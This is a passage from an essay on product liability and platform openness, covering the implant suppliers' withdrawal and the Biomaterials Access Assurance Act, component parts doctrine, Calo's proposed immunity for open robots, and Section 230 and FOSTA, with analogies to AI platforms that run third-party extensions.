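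The decline began in 1990, before Dow left in 1992 and DuPont announced its exit in 1993, so something else must have caused the early part of the fall, perhaps implant makers' anticipation of shortages. The decline grew as suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

The suppliers faced the lawsuits, but only their customers innovated less. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in the suppliers' patents for the affected plastics, even at DuPont. Implants brought in so little of the suppliers' revenue that losing those sales barely changed the value of a new plastic.

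### What the missing implants were worth

Galasso and Luo also estimate what patients, hospitals and manufacturers lost. FDA applications for high-risk devices fell by 0.14 a year in each category of implant, from which they calculate that about 16 fewer new implants a year reached the FDA. (The figures in the published appendix, 0.14 and 107 categories, multiply to 15.) For four common types of device, they multiply the number missing by the number of operations and by another study's estimate of how much each operation gains when doctors have one more device to choose from. This gives a loss of $20.3 billion a year. Most but not all hospitals would have considered a typical new device, which reduces the estimate to $11.9 billion. If only a fifth had, it would be $4.1 billion.

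These figures are very rough. Cardiac catheters account for about 70 per cent of the $20.3 billion, and the estimated gain per operation is based on devices sold between 2009 and 2015. More importantly, the calculation does not fully count the benefit of avoiding devices that would have failed. Some of the implants that were never developed might have been as bad as Vitek's. Patenting fell at every level of quality, including among the patents that later inventors cited most, so the withdrawal stopped more than trivial inventions. But citations measure influence, and a much-cited implant can still be dangerous.

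### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

The U.S. Congress gave suppliers relief through the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants. A supplier loses this protection if it also made or sold the implant, or if it delivered something that failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications and this caused the harm. A court may also treat a supplier as the maker or seller if it shares owners with the actual maker or seller and that company cannot pay. This makes it harder for a large company to avoid liability by putting its implant business into a subsidiary with no money.

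Congress found that suppliers were "very rarely" liable but were leaving partly because of legal costs. The Act therefore aims to get them out of court early:

1. The patient must name the implant's manufacturer as a defendant, unless it is out of reach or the law bars the claim.
2. The supplier asks the court to dismiss the case against it and may submit sworn statements in support. Until the court rules, the patient generally cannot demand documents or testimony, except on whether the material met its specifications.
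3. The court decides on the written filings and must dismiss the supplier unless one of the exceptions may apply.
4. The case against the manufacturer continues. Within 90 days of the final judgment, the patient or the manufacturer may ask to bring the supplier back.
5. The court may agree if the evidence shows that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. It must also find that the manufacturer should pay less as a result, or that the patient is unlikely to recover the full amount from the remaining defendants. Ordinary law then decides whether the supplier pays.

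The Act is closer to a safe harbour than an immunity, because suppliers must meet their specifications and may still be liable for their own negligence. But patients may find it hard to bring a supplier back into a case like Vitek's. They can do so only after a final judgment against the manufacturer, and the House Judiciary Committee acknowledges that bankruptcy law generally shields a bankrupt company from judgments. The Act also excludes claims over silicone gel breast implants, so it gave suppliers no protection in one of the two disputes that had led them to withdraw.

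Courts have applied the Act in suppliers' favour. *Suppliers and the Biomaterials Act* (Campillo and Costello, 2000) describes a suit over a loosened artificial hip in which the patient tried to add several suppliers as defendants. The manufacturer invoked the Act on their behalf, and a federal court in California kept them out. Galasso and Luo cite a trade article that counted five tests of the Act in its first 18 years; suppliers won all five. But *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a guide from the insurer Medmarc, warns suppliers that they still have to pay lawyers to obtain a dismissal, and also recommends indemnities and insurance.

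American implant patenting caught up again within four or five years of the Act. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act helped. The difference between the years before and after it is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.086, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. Implant makers had also found new suppliers and substitute materials, and had offered stronger indemnities and more insurance, any of which could have contributed to the recovery. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the lost years, so the earlier fall was probably a lasting loss rather than a delay.

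### Evidence against a general chill

The shortage was disputed at the time. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing, *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1997* (1997), a witness who supported the bill testified that at least 14 suppliers had stopped selling materials for medical devices. Representative Jerrold Nadler asked whether the industry was "crying wolf" and put into the record a letter from the FDA. The agency wrote that new silicone suppliers had emerged after Dow Corning left, and that no shortage or withdrawal of critical products had followed. The letter is consistent with the patent study, because manufacturers could have kept their existing devices on sale by spending money and staff time on finding new materials, leaving less of both for inventing new devices.

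Other studies have found that liability can encourage innovation. In the 1980s, large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their sales on research, according to a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore. This is a correlation, and firms with many new products might spend more on both. *Tort Reform and Innovation*, a 2017 study by Galasso and Luo, compared American states as they changed their laws. After a state limited the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers, inventors there patented fewer medical devices. The effect was strongest in fields where doctors were most likely to face a malpractice claim. One explanation is that doctors who might have to pay for injuries want equipment that prevents them.

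A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), looked at lawsuits against device makers themselves. It followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced a total of 37 mass litigations involving 215,483 individual cases. The litigations lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product in the same category. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

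The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The firms' overall patenting did not fall, and they filed more patents related to safety. Devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo point out in a summary of the study that the law must impose some cost on defendants to deter defective products.

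This result probably differs from the DuPont case because of what each defendant could do about the risk. A device maker can redesign its product, and it would lose its main business by leaving the market. DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant and lost almost nothing by leaving. An AI company held liable for an outside extension may be able to do more about the risk than DuPont could, but it can also drop the extension.

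### Would an AI platform withdraw?

Galasso and Luo expect a large supplier to withdraw from a risky industry when it sells the same product to many other industries, earns little from the risky one, cannot predict the harm, and has small customers who would go bankrupt if sued. They mention AI and robotics as fields where this might happen. AI platforms meet some of these conditions better than others.

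An assistant that serves programmers, students and accountants is a general-purpose product, and its owner could drop one kind of extension while keeping nearly all its customers. But the owner knows more about what extensions do than DuPont knew about implants. Every call and result passes through the assistant, although the owner can't see what happens on the extension maker's server. The owner can also stop the assistant from calling an extension on the day the owner learns of a fault, which nobody could do with implants already in patients' jaws.

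The implant case suggests that an AI platform would drop particular uses, such as payments or the control of home robots, before it closed to outsiders altogether. The implant market for polymers was worth about 0.005 per cent of what suppliers earned from other industries. Extensions as a whole are probably worth far more than that to an AI company, because an assistant that can't reach a user's files or calendar is much less useful. But a single category of extension may be worth very little. Suppose bill-paying extensions bring in $200,000 a year for a company with revenues of $1 billion. Four lawsuits at DuPont's average cost would use up that revenue, even if the company won them all.

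Harm from extensions is hard to predict at present, partly because a prompt injection can make a harmless tool damaging. Still, a platform can limit some losses in advance. If it caps each payment at $200, a single forged invoice can cost no more than that, and the user will probably notice the loss within weeks. By contrast, the surgeon whose warning DuPont passed on to Homsy had written that reactions to Teflon might not appear for two years. A payment cap does not limit physical injuries, such as those to a visitor whom a robot knocks down the steps, so these remain closer to the implant case.

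The condition about small customers applies to the two-person firm, but not to a bank that publishes its own extension. The bank could pay for the harm it caused and honor an indemnity it signed. A platform that feared lawsuits might therefore keep the bank and drop the small firm. Something similar happened with implants. The remaining suppliers asked for indemnities and proof of insurance, and patenting fell least among the six firms with the most patents.

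## Component rules: when the maker of a base product answers for an attachment

DuPont won nearly all its jaw implant cases with the help of the American component parts doctrine, which says that a company selling a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. AI platforms are usually in the reverse position, since they sell the main product and outsiders make the parts. Courts have also dealt with that arrangement, in cases about ships' pumps that needed asbestos and a loader that takes up to 150 attachments.

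### When a part maker is liable

The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of American law, states the doctrine in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A part maker is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The part is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The part maker substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

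Under California's component parts rule, a part can be defective because of its design, manufacture or warnings, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Tennessee Supreme Court, 2001) concerned a factory worker who lost three fingers and half his thumb in a metal press. The press had a safety beam that stopped the production line if anything crossed it. But the factory's layout put an unloading robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, which had made the press but had not designed the layout. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state followed the component parts doctrine. The court said it did, and that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine. It reasoned that without the doctrine, part makers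 would have to learn enough about each customer's product to second-guess its design.

A part maker may participate substantially by designing a part specifically for the finished product, helping to redesign the product to accept the part, or playing a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is merely giving technical advice about it.

A court could treat a home robot as one component of a larger product, the robot plus its extensions. The robot's maker would then be safest from liability if it published a general interface and paid little attention to what others built with it. Suppose one of its engineers notices that a small firm's extension makes the robot move dangerously. Helping the firm adapt the robot's controls would bring her employer closer to substantial participation, while ignoring the problem would not. The doctrine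 is good for openness, but it can reward a platform for ignoring dangerous extensions.

A federal court applied section 5 to an AI company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025). A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using chatbots on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had once worked. The judge wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if the app merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the judge let the claim proceed because the mother alleged that Google had also contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided computing services that the app could not have run without. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the order does not establish what Google did. It suggests that tailoring a model or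 service to one customer's product carries more risk than offering the same thing to everyone.

### Base products that need a dangerous part

Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, two US Navy veterans, developed cancer after working on ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines released asbestos fibres. The equipment makers had often delivered them as bare metal, and the Navy had added the asbestos later. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt, and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune from suit, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn about the asbestos.

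Before the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), lower courts disagreed about such claims. Some held makers liable if they could foresee that buyers would use their product with the dangerous part. Others accepted the "bare-metal defence", under which a maker does not answer for a part it did not make, sell or install, even if its product needs that part and it knows of the danger. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose a rule between these two. A maker must warn users when:

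1. its product requires the part;
2. it knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses; and
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product also counts as requiring a part if the maker tells buyers to add it, if the product is useless without it, or if the maker installs a similar part that will need replacing.

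The majority thought that a foreseeability rule would force makers to imagine every possible combination and would give users too many warnings. But they also thought the bare-metal defence went too far, because a pump maker often knows more than the insulation maker about the dangers of the finished pump, and can usually add a warning cheaply. Their rule applies only to maritime cases, and they sent these back to the trial court without deciding who should pay.

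Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that the asbestos makers were best placed to warn about asbestos, and that sharing the duty would weaken their incentive to do so. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He also expected disputes over whether a product "required" a part or merely worked better with it. He suspected that the Court ruled against the equipment makers partly because they were among the few defendants left with money.

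Under the phrase "has reason to know", a platform would benefit less from ignorance than it does under section 5. But a maker can satisfy the duty with a warning label, without making anything safer. It can also avoid the duty by designing a product that doesn't need the dangerous part. Most assistants don't need any particular extension to work, so a similar rule outside maritime law would seldom require a warning about one. A platform that told users to install a specific extension would be more exposed to liability.

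Warnings about extensions may also be less useful than warnings about asbestos, because a sailor who knows about the fibres can wear a mask, while a user who reads that extensions may behave unexpectedly can do little except avoid them.

### A loader with 150 attachments

Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader with a bucket for digging and moving soil. A small tree slid past the bucket into the open cab and crushed him. His family's expert said a door kit sold by Bobcat could have saved him. The kit was standard with attachments likely to throw debris into the cab, such as a brush saw, but with the bucket it was an option costing $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million and put half the fault on the rental company and half on the loader's maker and distributor.

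New York law protects a maker that offers a safety device as an option if three conditions hold. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the device is available. There must be normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device. And the buyer must be able to weigh the device's benefits and risks for the uses it has in mind.

In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for the maker and distributor, after the trial judge had refused to put these conditions to the jury and had told it to consider whether the loader was safe for the "rental market". The family's expert had argued that a machine going to a rental company should carry every available safety device. The majority replied that this could make a loader with so many attachments prohibitively expensive. It did not decide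 whether Bobcat met the three conditions. Judge Jenny Rivera dissented, arguing that the renter was best placed to weigh the risk, but that the evidence did not show he knew enough to do so.

Bobcat sold the bucket itself, so the case does not settle who is liable for a third party's attachment. But the loader is a useful model of an interface with protections that vary with the risk. A robot maker could likewise block a calendar extension from using the motors, and let a delivery extension use them only with a collision sensor switched on. New York's rule rewards a maker for developing such protections and telling buyers about them. But it can also let the maker charge extra for them and leave the buyer to decide whether they are needed. A bus company or a rental firm may be able to make that decision well, but a family with its first robot probably can't.

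### Calo's argument about open robots

Calo wrote before either decision, and his worry was that the law would protect makers of open robots too little. His argument has six steps:

1. Open robots have no set purpose, run outsiders' software and accept new parts.
2. They can injure people, so their makers can't rely on the doctrines that protect software companies from claims over purely financial loss. Earlier suits over physical harm from software had usually involved products with one known task.
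3. The maker can't foresee everything that outsiders will build. It may still be liable, because the law often asks only whether the maker could have foreseen the general kind of harm.
4. After an accident, it is hard to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or an app was to blame, especially if the software has many authors.
5. The usual defences become weaker. If a Roomba vacuum cleaner runs over a pet's tail, its maker, iRobot, may have to pay. If the owner has reprogrammed it to dodge traffic, as people have done in imitation of the video game *Frogger*, iRobot can argue misuse. The maker of an open robot has invited people to alter it and put it to new uses.
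6. Early owners will include elderly and disabled people, who make sympathetic claimants, and the robot makers will have money.

From this, Calo concluded that one or more prominent lawsuits "could move nearly every serious player to a closed model".

The fourth step could also help the maker, since claimants normally have to prove what caused their injuries. Calo answers in *The Need to Be Open* that claimants will sue whoever has money, and that courts may leave the defendants to work out the cause. The fifth step is weaker if a court applies the component parts doctrine to a robot that is not itself defective. But even a maker with a good defence has to pay lawyers, and DuPont's withdrawal supports Calo's point that the prospect of being sued can deter a company that would probably win.

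### Selective immunity and insurance

Calo proposed that Congress bar suits against makers and distributors of open robotic platforms over injuries caused by how the owner chose to use the robot, third-party software the owner chose to run, or hardware the owner added or changed. Under this proposal, if third-party yard-work software made a robot break a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker. He modelled the proposal on Section 230 and a 2005 law that shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products.

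Calo rejected blanket immunity for robot makers because it would remove a reason to build safe robots. Victims could still sue if an unmodified robot was running its maker's own software, or if negligent platform design was the sole cause of the damage. Companies that write robot software would get no immunity, since they can better anticipate what people will do with it. Calo also thought Congress could let the protection lapse as the industry matured. His earlier post, *Robotics & The Law*, went further in one respect and suggested immunity for harm caused by a robot's safety features, comparable to the injuries airbags sometimes cause.

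Immunity for the maker might leave victims with claims against owners who can't pay. Calo feared that the sight of uncompensated victims could hold back open robots as much as lawsuits would. He therefore suggested encouraging or requiring owners to buy insurance. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, the jobs it did, and perhaps whether it would meet children or strangers. A small entertainment robot might need little or none, while one that patrolled a car park would need a lot.

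Calo saw that under this scheme an owner could insure a harmless robot cheaply, then add a dangerous attachment or program without telling the insurer. A platform that handled the installation could notify the insurer automatically, but only if owners could not install extensions any other way. Insurance that tracked the risk closely might therefore require a less open platform.

### Objections, and what robot makers did

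Calo's exception for negligent design requires the victim to prove that the platform's design was *entirely* responsible for the injury. Victims could rarely prove this if, as he argues, several pieces of hardware and software may contribute to an injury and their effects are hard to separate. Elsewhere in the article he describes a looser test, under which the victim must show that the problem was clearly related to the platform's design. The choice between these tests could decide most serious cases.

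The immunity would also remove liability when the add-on maker has no money and the victim never agreed to the risk, the case in which Hua and Spier's model most strongly supports liability. Calo argues that makers would still care about their reputations and that regulators could act. But buyers may not hear about injuries to other people's visitors, and regulators can act only if they know which extensions are causing injuries.

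In *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), law professor F. Patrick Hubbard argued more generally that existing law already fairly balances innovation with compensation for injuries, and that it does not need fundamental change to deal with robots.

Robot makers do not seem to have closed their products as Calo feared. In *The Need to Be Open*, he reported that the open model was gaining momentum. iRobot had shown a robot designed to run third-party apps, and Microsoft had released tools for developers to use its Kinect sensor. Sony had earlier tried to stop owners of its robot dog, AIBO, from sharing software for it, but it cited copyright as the reason. After a backlash, Sony released a developer kit.

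The drone maker DJI has offered software kits to outside developers since 2014, and Boston Dynamics sells its four-legged robot, Spot, with interfaces for outside software and equipment. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The pledge restricted what add-ons could do, but the companies cited ethics and public trust rather than lawsuits.

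These examples count against the prediction that makers would close their platforms without an immunity. They are weaker evidence about household robots, because many of these machines go to businesses, where workers' compensation schemes limit what injured employees can claim from their employers. The examples also exclude any open robots that investors declined to fund.

### A driving kit and an insulin pump

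In 2016, the start-up comma.ai planned to sell a $999 add-on kit that would steer certain Honda and Acura cars within their lanes and adjust their speed. The kit used the car's own internal commands, according to Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016). In a letter on October 27, the US road safety regulator urged the company to delay sales until it could ensure the kit was safe. The company faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it did not answer the letter's 15 questions, according to The Drive's *Hacker George Hotz Cans His Plug-And-Play Self-Driving Car System*.

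The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit the next day, writing that dealing with regulators and lawyers "isn't worth it". But Korosec (2016) reported in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that on November 30, comma.ai published the software and the hardware plans for anyone to use. Within half a day, people were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. Korosec wrote that one aim of the release was to get around regulators. Hotz also hoped to gather driving data from hobbyists, and said 100 users would give him the second-largest self-driving network, after Tesla's.

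The letter came from a regulator, so the episode is only indirect evidence about liability. But it shows that a company under legal pressure may stop selling a product without giving up on openness. The software became available to more people, for more cars, but not in a finished product from a company that had answered the regulator's questions. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* argued that those questions were reasonable, since most were about what the company had done to make the kit safe.

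The FDA took a different approach to automated insulin delivery. These systems have a sensor that measures glucose, a controller that calculates the dose, and a pump that delivers it. The first such systems on the American market were fixed combinations. In 2018 and 2019, the FDA created a separate device class for each part, so that patients could combine parts from different companies. Under its regulation for the pumps, the maker must design its pump to:

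- verify the identity of any device that connects to it;
- tell the controller about its own condition, such as how much battery and insulin are left;
- keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified limits;
- maintain safe treatment if the connection fails; and
- record the commands it receives, its responses, and any alarms or lost connections.

The pump maker must also have a procedure for sharing the interface specification with other companies and checking that they have implemented it correctly. The sensor maker has to meet accuracy standards, and the controller maker has to show that its dosing works. Each company is responsible for its own device, but the pump maker must also make sure its pump can handle errors from other devices. The records also help with Calo's fourth step, because investigators can see whether the controller commanded too much insulin or the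 pump delivered more than the commanded dose.

These rules do not determine who pays an injured patient. They also leave the system less open than a robot or an assistant with a public interface. A patient can mix devices from several companies, but each company needs FDA permission to sell its part, and a two-person firm might not be able to afford the testing.

### The visitor on the steps

Suppose the two-person firm's bill-paying extension sends a home robot to the front door at full speed, and the robot knocks a visitor down the steps. The injury costs $600,000, and the firm can pay only $200,000. Whether the visitor can recover the other $400,000 from the robot's maker depends on the liability rule and the facts.

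| Rule | The robot's maker may have to pay if |
|---|---|
| Component parts doctrine | the robot was defective in itself, or its maker substantially participated in a defective integration with the extension |
| *DeVries* duty to warn, if a court applied it on land | the robot required that extension, the maker had reason to know of a danger that users would not realise, and a missing warning led to the injury |
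| New York's rule on optional safety devices | the robot was defective without a collision sensor that the maker sold as an extra, and the owner was not equipped to judge whether to buy it |
| Calo's immunity | negligent design of the robot caused the fall entirely |

The duty to warn helps this visitor least. The robot probably works without the bill-paying extension, and the visitor would never see a warning given to the owner.

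The robot's own design matters more. Suppose one robot in 50,000 causes such an injury during its working life, and a speed limit near people would prevent it for $5 per robot. The expected loss is $12 per robot, so the maker should add the limit. If it doesn't, the visitor can argue that the robot was defective whatever extension it was running, and the component parts doctrine doesn't protect the maker. Under the stricter version of Calo's test, the maker could escape liability by arguing that the extension's command also contributed to the fall.

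The component parts doctrine would therefore give the robot's maker a reason to add the speed limit, while Calo's immunity might not. The maker could then keep accepting extensions from anyone, though the limit would restrict what those extensions could make the robot do. The maker might still have to pay lawyers to prove that the robot was sound.

The doctrine is harder to apply if the owner never chose the bill-paying extension for this job. Applying Section 5 requires identifying who integrated the parts, and that may be the platform when an assistant selects an extension while it is running.

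## Immunity: what Section 230 did for openness and for safety

Calo modelled his proposed immunity for robot makers on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which since 1996 has protected American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Like an AI assistant with third-party extensions, such a website earns money by being open, and the person who causes harm through it is often anonymous or has no money. In 2018, Congress removed part of the immunity, which gives some evidence of how websites behave with and without it.

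### Two rulings about online forums

Under American libel law, a newspaper can be liable for a false statement it prints even if an outsider wrote it. A bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the statement. In the early 1990s, courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

CompuServe's subscribers could read *Rumorville*, a newsletter about broadcast journalism that another firm wrote and CompuServe did not check. The developers of a competing service sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop and ruled in its favour because it had no reason to know about the disputed statements.

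Prodigy presented itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts. An anonymous user of its finance forum accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy's control over its forums made it a publisher, like a newspaper.

After these rulings, a company could most easily protect itself from liability by not reviewing what its users posted. A service that removed nine libels out of ten might have to pay damages for the tenth, while one that removed none was probably safe until somebody complained.

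### The immunity and how far it reaches

Congress responded with two provisions. Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that supply tools for blocking such material. The immunity has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

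The first provision left open whether a service could still be liable, as a bookshop is, once it knew about a harmful post. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against AOL resolved that question. In 1995, an anonymous AOL user posted advertisements with Zeran's phone number for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he received death threats. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. He sued AOL for acting too slowly and for failing to screen out the later advertisements.

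A federal appeals court ruled against Zeran in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the court held that the law bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. The judges thought that if services could be held liable after a complaint, they would delete whatever anyone complained about, because deleting a post takes less work than investigating it. They also thought such liability would again discourage services from checking what users post.

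AOL's protection therefore did not depend on how it had handled Zeran's complaints. If the same rule covered extensions, a platform could receive 500 reports that a bill-paying extension was paying forged invoices, leave it in the directory, and owe nothing for publishing it.

### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

Backpage was the largest American site for sex advertisements, with $135 million in revenue in 2015. A Senate investigation found that its staff had deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from advertisements before publishing them, which hid signs that the person for sale was a child. Victims sued, but a federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2016, saying "the remedy is through legislation", according to a later ruling on FindLaw.

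Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, in March 2018. The president signed it on April 11. It made three changes:

- Victims could sue a website under the federal trafficking statute if the conduct behind the claim violated that statute's criminal provision.
- States could prosecute websites for trafficking and for some promotion of prostitution.
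- Running an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution became a federal crime. The maximum sentence was 25 years if the service promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded its contribution to trafficking.

FOSTA kept the protection for good-faith removal, so it did not fully restore the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* had created. But a site that reviewed its advertisements would learn more about them, and prosecutors might use that knowledge against it.

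### Who closed and who tightened their rules

The Senate passed the bill on March 21. Two days later, before it became law, Craigslist took down the personals section of its American site. The company wrote that any service could be misused and that "we can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services", according to KQED. DuPont had reasoned similarly. Craigslist could give up one section, and the people who used it for lawful dating, without endangering its ads for jobs and flats.

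Reddit acted even sooner, as Brown (2018) reported in *Hours After FOSTA Passes, Reddit Bans 'Escorts' and 'SugarDaddy' Communities*. It removed particular forums but stayed open to posts on almost everything else. The advocacy group C-Fam listed many other responses from the same week. In the conference draft *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues used archived web pages to find out how the remaining sex advertising sites changed their terms.

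| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Closed a site or section | Craigslist's US personals; Cityvibe, an escort site |
| Shut out American users | The Erotic Review, a review site, until December 2019 |
| Moved its registration abroad | Doublelist, to Paris; Tryst, to the UK |
| Stayed open under stricter rules | Reddit, which banned the sale of sex acts and drugs; Slixa and Adultsearch, which tightened their terms on trafficking |

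Backpage does not belong in the table because the Justice Department seized it on April 6, after a money laundering indictment and before FOSTA was in force.

Craigslist's closure is good evidence for the chilling argument, because it came before both the seizure and the president's signature. But Craigslist had already closed its adult section in 2010, under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, when Section 230 still protected it in full. Payment processors and Apple's app store also restricted sexual content long before FOSTA, as *FOSTA, Explicit Content Bans, and Free Speech* describes. Sites therefore had reasons to drop sexual advertisements that immunity from lawsuits did not remove. FOSTA also threatened site owners with prison, so it probably caused more closures than liability for damages alone would have.

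The new liability was hardly used in its first three years. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, found one prosecution under the new federal crime by March 2021, and one suit for damages under the same section, which a court had dismissed. Prosecutors told GAO that older laws were working well. Between 2014 and 2020, they had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such sites, mostly under racketeering and money laundering statutes. FOSTA also allowed suits under the older trafficking statute, but GAO's count leaves these out. In one such suit, against Reddit, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that victims must show the website itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking.

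The law also turned out to be narrower than many companies had feared. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FOSTA but held that it "does not proscribe facilitating prostitution more generally", according to *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), an announcement by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, one of the groups that had challenged the law. Craigslist had closed its personals five years earlier. A platform that has to decide within days will respond to the broadest plausible reading of a new law, so a vague liability law can lead platforms to close more services than the courts' eventual reading would justify.

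### What happened to safety

FOSTA's supporters expected it to reduce trafficking, while its opponents expected it to endanger sex workers by removing a way to screen clients. Research on the earlier spread of online ads for sex work supports the opponents' concern. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, compared American cities that got Craigslist's erotic services section at different times. They estimate that the section reduced killings of women by 12 to 18 per cent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 per cent, perhaps because sex workers could screen clients and meet them indoors. *Negotiated Safety?* found a similar association for Backpage and homicide.

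The closures do not seem to have had the reverse effect. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied up to 153 cities in 2017 and 2018. They reasoned that if losing Craigslist's personals and Backpage mattered, crime should have changed most where the two sites carried the most sex advertisements per person. They found no significant effect on trafficking reports, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women.

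The likely explanation is that the market moved to other sites. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from the two sites had led to about 0.73 new ones elsewhere, and about three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. GAO found that the move abroad made it harder for investigators to collect evidence. If an agent platform closed its directory, users might similarly install the same extensions from places that nobody reviews.

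Zeng and colleagues call their results precise, but this is doubtful for the rarer crimes. They estimate that killings of women fell by 1.6 per cent. The standard error implies a range from a fall of roughly 23 per cent to a rise of 20 per cent. If Craigslist's section had reduced killings by 12 to 18 per cent, undoing that would raise them by 14 to 22 per cent, and the study cannot rule out most of that range. The range for trafficking reports is wider still.

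Zeng, Chen and colleagues report a possible benefit of FOSTA in their draft. On a site where customers reviewed sex workers, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to older ones after the law passed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that fewer minors were for sale, since a smaller supply usually raises prices. But the ages were the customers' guesses, the youngest category on the site was 18 to 24, and a greater risk of arrest could also have raised prices. If the interpretation is right, the stricter terms on the surviving sites may have helped, and liability would have made the platforms that stayed open take more care.

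### Did immunity make websites careless?

According to Browning's *A Product by Any Other Name?*, the law professors Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes wrote that courts had turned Section 230 into "a mighty fortress" for platforms. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform without liability has no reason to screen out harmful customers, and Backpage behaved much like that platform. Its staff did work on the advertisements, but they made illegal ones harder to recognise.

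The dating app Grindr shows the same weakness without the criminal intent. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him that sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said the company ignored about 100 complaints. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, largely under Section 230. Herrick had already stopped using Grindr, so he could not punish the company by leaving.

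Defenders of the law reply that courts granted immunity less often than critics suggest. According to a review that Browning cites, judges declined to grant full immunity in about half of the Section 230 opinions published in the year to June 2016. That figure probably understates the protection, because lawyers rarely file cases they expect to lose at once. A better reply is that the immunity never covered the person who wrote the post or a website that committed a federal crime. Prosecutors acted against Backpage without needing FOSTA. But neither limit helps someone in Herrick's position, whose harasser may have no money and whose complaint against the website is about neglect.

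The other main argument for Section 230 is about legal costs. A small website could not afford many lawsuits like DuPont's, even if it won them all. Section 230 often let a site end a case at the first hearing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, weakened this benefit in August 2026 when it held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued, as Mike Masnick reports in Techdirt's *section 230* archive. Masnick, a critic of the ruling, argues that early dismissal was the law's most important effect. A website with a good defence can still win, but it may have to pay for more of the case first.

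### From posts to product design

Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Their parents alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour.

To use Section 230, a company must show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Snap failed to meet the second and third requirements. The parents were suing Snap as a product designer. Snap had made the filter at issue itself and could have removed it without changing anything a user had posted.

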